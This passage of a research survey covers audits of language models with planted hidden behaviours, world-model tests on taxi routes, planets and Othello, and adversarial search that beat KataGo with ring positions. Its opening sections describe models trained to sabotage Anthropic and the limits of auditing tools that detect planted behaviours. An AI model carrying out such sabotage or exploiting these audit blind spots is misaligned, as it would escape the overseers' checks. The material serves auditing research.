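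These success rates do not count false alarms, so an agent with ten guesses can succeed by being right once and wrong nine times. *AuditBench* also does not report audits of models without a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include such models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Flipping a coin for each of the five models would give a perfect result about once in 32 attempts. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so this test was easier than *AuditBench*.

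*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also uses matched controls. The method trains a small share of a model's parameters and measures how quickly a suspected behaviour spreads. For all five behaviours tested, a model that already had the behaviour in narrow situations was quicker than its control to show it broadly. As with most semantic tests, the tester needs to already suspect the behaviour.

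### Whether planted rules are easier to find

Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between a trigger and its answer, so natural faults may be much harder to find. Training on a narrow subject leaves other traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the internal activity of 33 language models before and after such training. They averaged the difference over 10,000 unrelated texts, using only the first few words of each. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, yet the words that best matched its average difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

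An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Success on such models may therefore come from detecting traces left by planting the rule, which a naturally learned rule might not leave. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the training.

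A direct test would compare a planted rule with the same rule learned in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) came close in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to plant three harmless habits in small language models. One habit was mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They adjusted the training so that versions of a model with the same habit showed it about equally often. In one method, they worked the habit into the data for a late stage of the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end.

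One of their tests used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracles led to the right habit in 41.1% of attempts on average, but in only 10.8% when the habit was in the original training data. The average was 16.3% for models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's answers. These differences cannot come from how often the models showed the habit, so they are good evidence that the usual ways of planting habits make tools that read internal activity look better than they are. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the size of the effect in larger ones is unknown.

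Mixing unrelated material into the training data is a less dependable remedy. Minder and colleagues found that it removed most of the traces, but in eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, it made the habit clearly harder for the oracles to find in two cases and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

Careless planting can also make a rule harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the models from *Pando* had lost some of their general ability, scoring 85.7% of the original model's result on a conversation test. When they retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most ability. In a separate experiment, they planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in 163 medical models. The racial bias showed more clearly in the reasoning and internal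 activity of the more medically accurate models, but the bias about sex showed less clearly in the internal activity of models that were better at conversation. Making planted models more realistic therefore does not always make the rule harder to find.

The comparison also depends on how the tester chooses inputs. A trigger such as the smiley patch affects the output only when the input contains it, so random sampling is much less likely to reveal it than to reveal a natural shortcut that affects ordinary inputs, as the sky rule does. Methods that examine the network's internals find planted triggers more easily than natural shortcuts, because planting can leave traces inside the network even when the input lacks the trigger.

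Planted rules are also unusual in having a short description, since someone had to write it before training. Dunn and colleagues ran their search on an EfficientNet without planted faults, using the same pairs of classes. The search produced at least 200 failures for every pair, including palaces that the network called castles, but the failures followed no simple rule like the one about the sky. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such networks rely mainly on features that people have no words for. If so, a method's success with planted rules is a poor guide to how often it will let a tester describe a rule that a network learned without planting.

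## Comparisons on route-finding and the game of Go

Street maps and board games let testers check a network without planting a rule. Nobody knows beforehand which rule the network has learned, but the task has exact rules, so a program can check the outputs. For example, it can check whether a street leads north from a given corner. In Go, it can check which moves are legal and who has won, although nobody can calculate the best move in most positions. Testers can therefore generate millions of new inputs without asking anyone to label them, which removes most of the oracle problem.

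### Taxi routes in Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions lists an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

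One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and one from random walks. On new pairs of origins and destinations, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid. The network that learned from shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. Random detours used a legal turn picked at random, and adversarial detours used the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

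| Training data | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-shortest routes | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-shortest routes | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

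The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. At a detour rate of 1%, roughly two-thirds of such rides would have no detour, which is close to the share that succeeded. A single detour was therefore probably enough to make a ride fail in most cases.

Random and adversarial detours had similar effects on the networks trained on shortest or near-shortest routes. The difference is clear only for the random-walk network at the highest rate. This comparison probably understates the harm an adversary could do, because each adversarial detour is only the turn the network ranks lowest at one corner. A search over whole routes might find more damaging combinations.

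### Same place, different place

Nearly 100% of the networks' preferred next turns were legal in ordinary rides, but legality is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues show why with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

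They therefore ran two tests on longer continuations. In both, they counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

- The compression test takes two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Exactly the same continuations are legal after both, so the network should accept the same ones. The score is the average share of pairs for which it does.
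- The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different situations, so that some continuations are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of the shortest such continuations that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences the network makes that are real.

A low recall is a kind of invariance failure. The random-walk network had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.99, but a compression score of only 0.50. It distinguished between places but often treated two routes to the same place differently. The network trained on shortest routes had a recall of 0.20, a precision of 0.35 and a compression score of 0.10.

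Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their program added a false street only when a route could not be drawn with real ones. The resulting map included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would need bridges to cross over others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

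### Evidence from inside the network

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were far from recovering the street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) disputes this for the random-walk network. They found a pattern of internal activity for each intersection. At 99.6% of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position on new rides with at least 90% accuracy.

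To check that the network uses the patterns, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's current position with the one for a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would be right from that other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections instead.

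They argue that the network has learned a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so a wrong position can take over when the signal for the true one weakens. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of ordinary rides like those in training and 5.4% of the test rides, but they account for 57% of the rides that left the real streets. Repeated detours push the taxi into these situations, though a single detour does no special harm.

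The control with random errors does not rule out this explanation, because it spread the errors evenly instead of concentrating them late in long rides. Beckmann and colleagues also question the compression test. In all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had located the taxi correctly after both routes, and the failures arose later, during the continuations.

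When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, success with adversarial detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their account, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed. The account also doesn't extend to the other two networks. Only 12.7% of intersections passed the 90% test in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on near-shortest routes, so the original conclusion may be right for those two.

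Saying that the network has a good map but loses track of its position late in long rides describes the learned rule better than saying that its map is incoherent, because the first description lets a tester predict which rides will fail. A tester could have found that pattern by sorting the failed rides by length and distance, but needed the internal edits to show that the network contained the map.

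Longer training also seems to help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With random detours at 75% of turns, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% in the original study. When they also trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state, 95% of its routes were valid.

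### Planets and Othello

In a follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a limited number of examples to predict the force of gravity on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

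The transformer predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different formula to each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

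The transformer's poor force predictions are good evidence that it did not readily apply Newton's law to the new task. The five formulas are weaker evidence that it used five different laws, because a formula search will return a formula for any set of bad predictions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply, treats the failure as unexplained and examines which built-in assumptions would lead a transformer to learn the forces.

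Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They suggest that such networks group positions by which moves are legal. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, alongside its detailed map. The grouping helped, because a network that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still choose a legal turn. A network that groups positions by legal moves may therefore also have a fuller description of the situation.

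### How a search beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, a freely available program from 2019, plays better than human professionals in ordinary games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to find KataGo's weaknesses, much as Uesato and colleagues searched for failures in simulated drivers.

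The adversary started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could query that network on any position but, unlike PGD, could not use its gradient. The untrained adversary would lose every game against a strong opponent and learn little, so it first played early versions of KataGo and then stronger ones.

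The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second adversary won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The second adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even at 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games, though with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

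The adversary loses to amateurs, so it must have been exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimates that large rings of stones that are not already safe arise in fewer than one game in 1,000, so a random sample of ordinary games would seldom include one.

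### What people learned from the games

One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage. Others have since used the method against several other leading programs.

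The attack may transfer to other programs better when people play it than when the adversary does. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero, which the expert also beat by hand. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the adversary still chose its moves as if its opponent would reply like KataGo.

Wu proposed a more detailed explanation in 2023, in the discussion of the forum post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. This counts each liberty once if the group branches like a tree, but if the group forms a ring, the totals can travel around it and include the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties might then seem to have ten, and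 KataGo would evaluate the position as if it had time to play elsewhere.

Wu edited positions to test whether the ring mattered. KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring matters, but it does not show how the network counts. Wu was more than 70% confident that, broadly, the network's design and the rarity of rings had together led KataGo to learn a simple method that usually works.

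### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start a small share of its training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others by training new adversaries against the repaired programs. The table gives results when the program examines 65,536 positions per move.

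| Repair | Games won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used rings. The program from the nine rounds could beat every earlier adversary, so it had learned to handle the attacks used in its training. People find the different kinds of ring about equally easy to defend against, but training the program on some kinds did not protect it against others.

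The vision transformer has the same fault even though it can compare distant points directly, so the fault does not require a convolutional network. Double counting, Wu's explanation, therefore cannot be the only reason programs misjudge rings, unless transformers learn a similar method. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

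A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers has looked more promising. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, used this design to reduce the attack's estimated success from 70.44% to 23.91%, but they based the estimate on 24 existing games. The other repairs also worked against known attacks, so only a new search for attacks on this network would show whether the weakness has gone.

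A KataGo developer offered an explanation in a 2024 comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the repairs. Go has an enormous variety of capturing races, and self-play covers the ordinary ones fairly well. Races involving rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn separately, and what it learns from ordinary races does not carry over to them well enough. There are probably many flaws of this kind, and each adversary's search ends once it has found one or two. This explains why repairing one flaw leaves others, and the explanation does not depend on the type of network.

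Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use rings. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but the recapture is illegal under the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position. The adversary won 91% of games this way when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. Changing the rule therefore directly exposed an invariance failure.

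### Combining the methods, and the need for exact rules

The search found losing games that ordinary play had not exposed, but it did not show why KataGo lost them. People who read the games described the flaw as "KataGo misjudges large rings", and this description was good enough for them to win new games. Tests on edited positions then confirmed that the ring mattered. Further searches found more kinds of ring and the superko fault, which the description did not cover.

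This worked partly because Go has exact rules. Any sequence of legal moves leads to a valid position, and the final score shows who won, so the search could run for thousands of computer-days without a person checking its results. A search that makes large changes to photographs has no such guarantee, so people have to check whether the failures it reports are real.

For the compression and distinction tests, the tester must also know which inputs lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a finite list of states and known rules for moving between them. To apply it to language models, they had to use small logic puzzles, such as working out where three people are sitting from a list of clues. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. For an ordinary conversation, nobody can list the states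 or prove that two different openings should allow the same replies.

Go players already had words for groups, liberties and rings, so they could describe what the adversary was exploiting. A search on an image classifier may instead find a non-robust feature that people have no words for.
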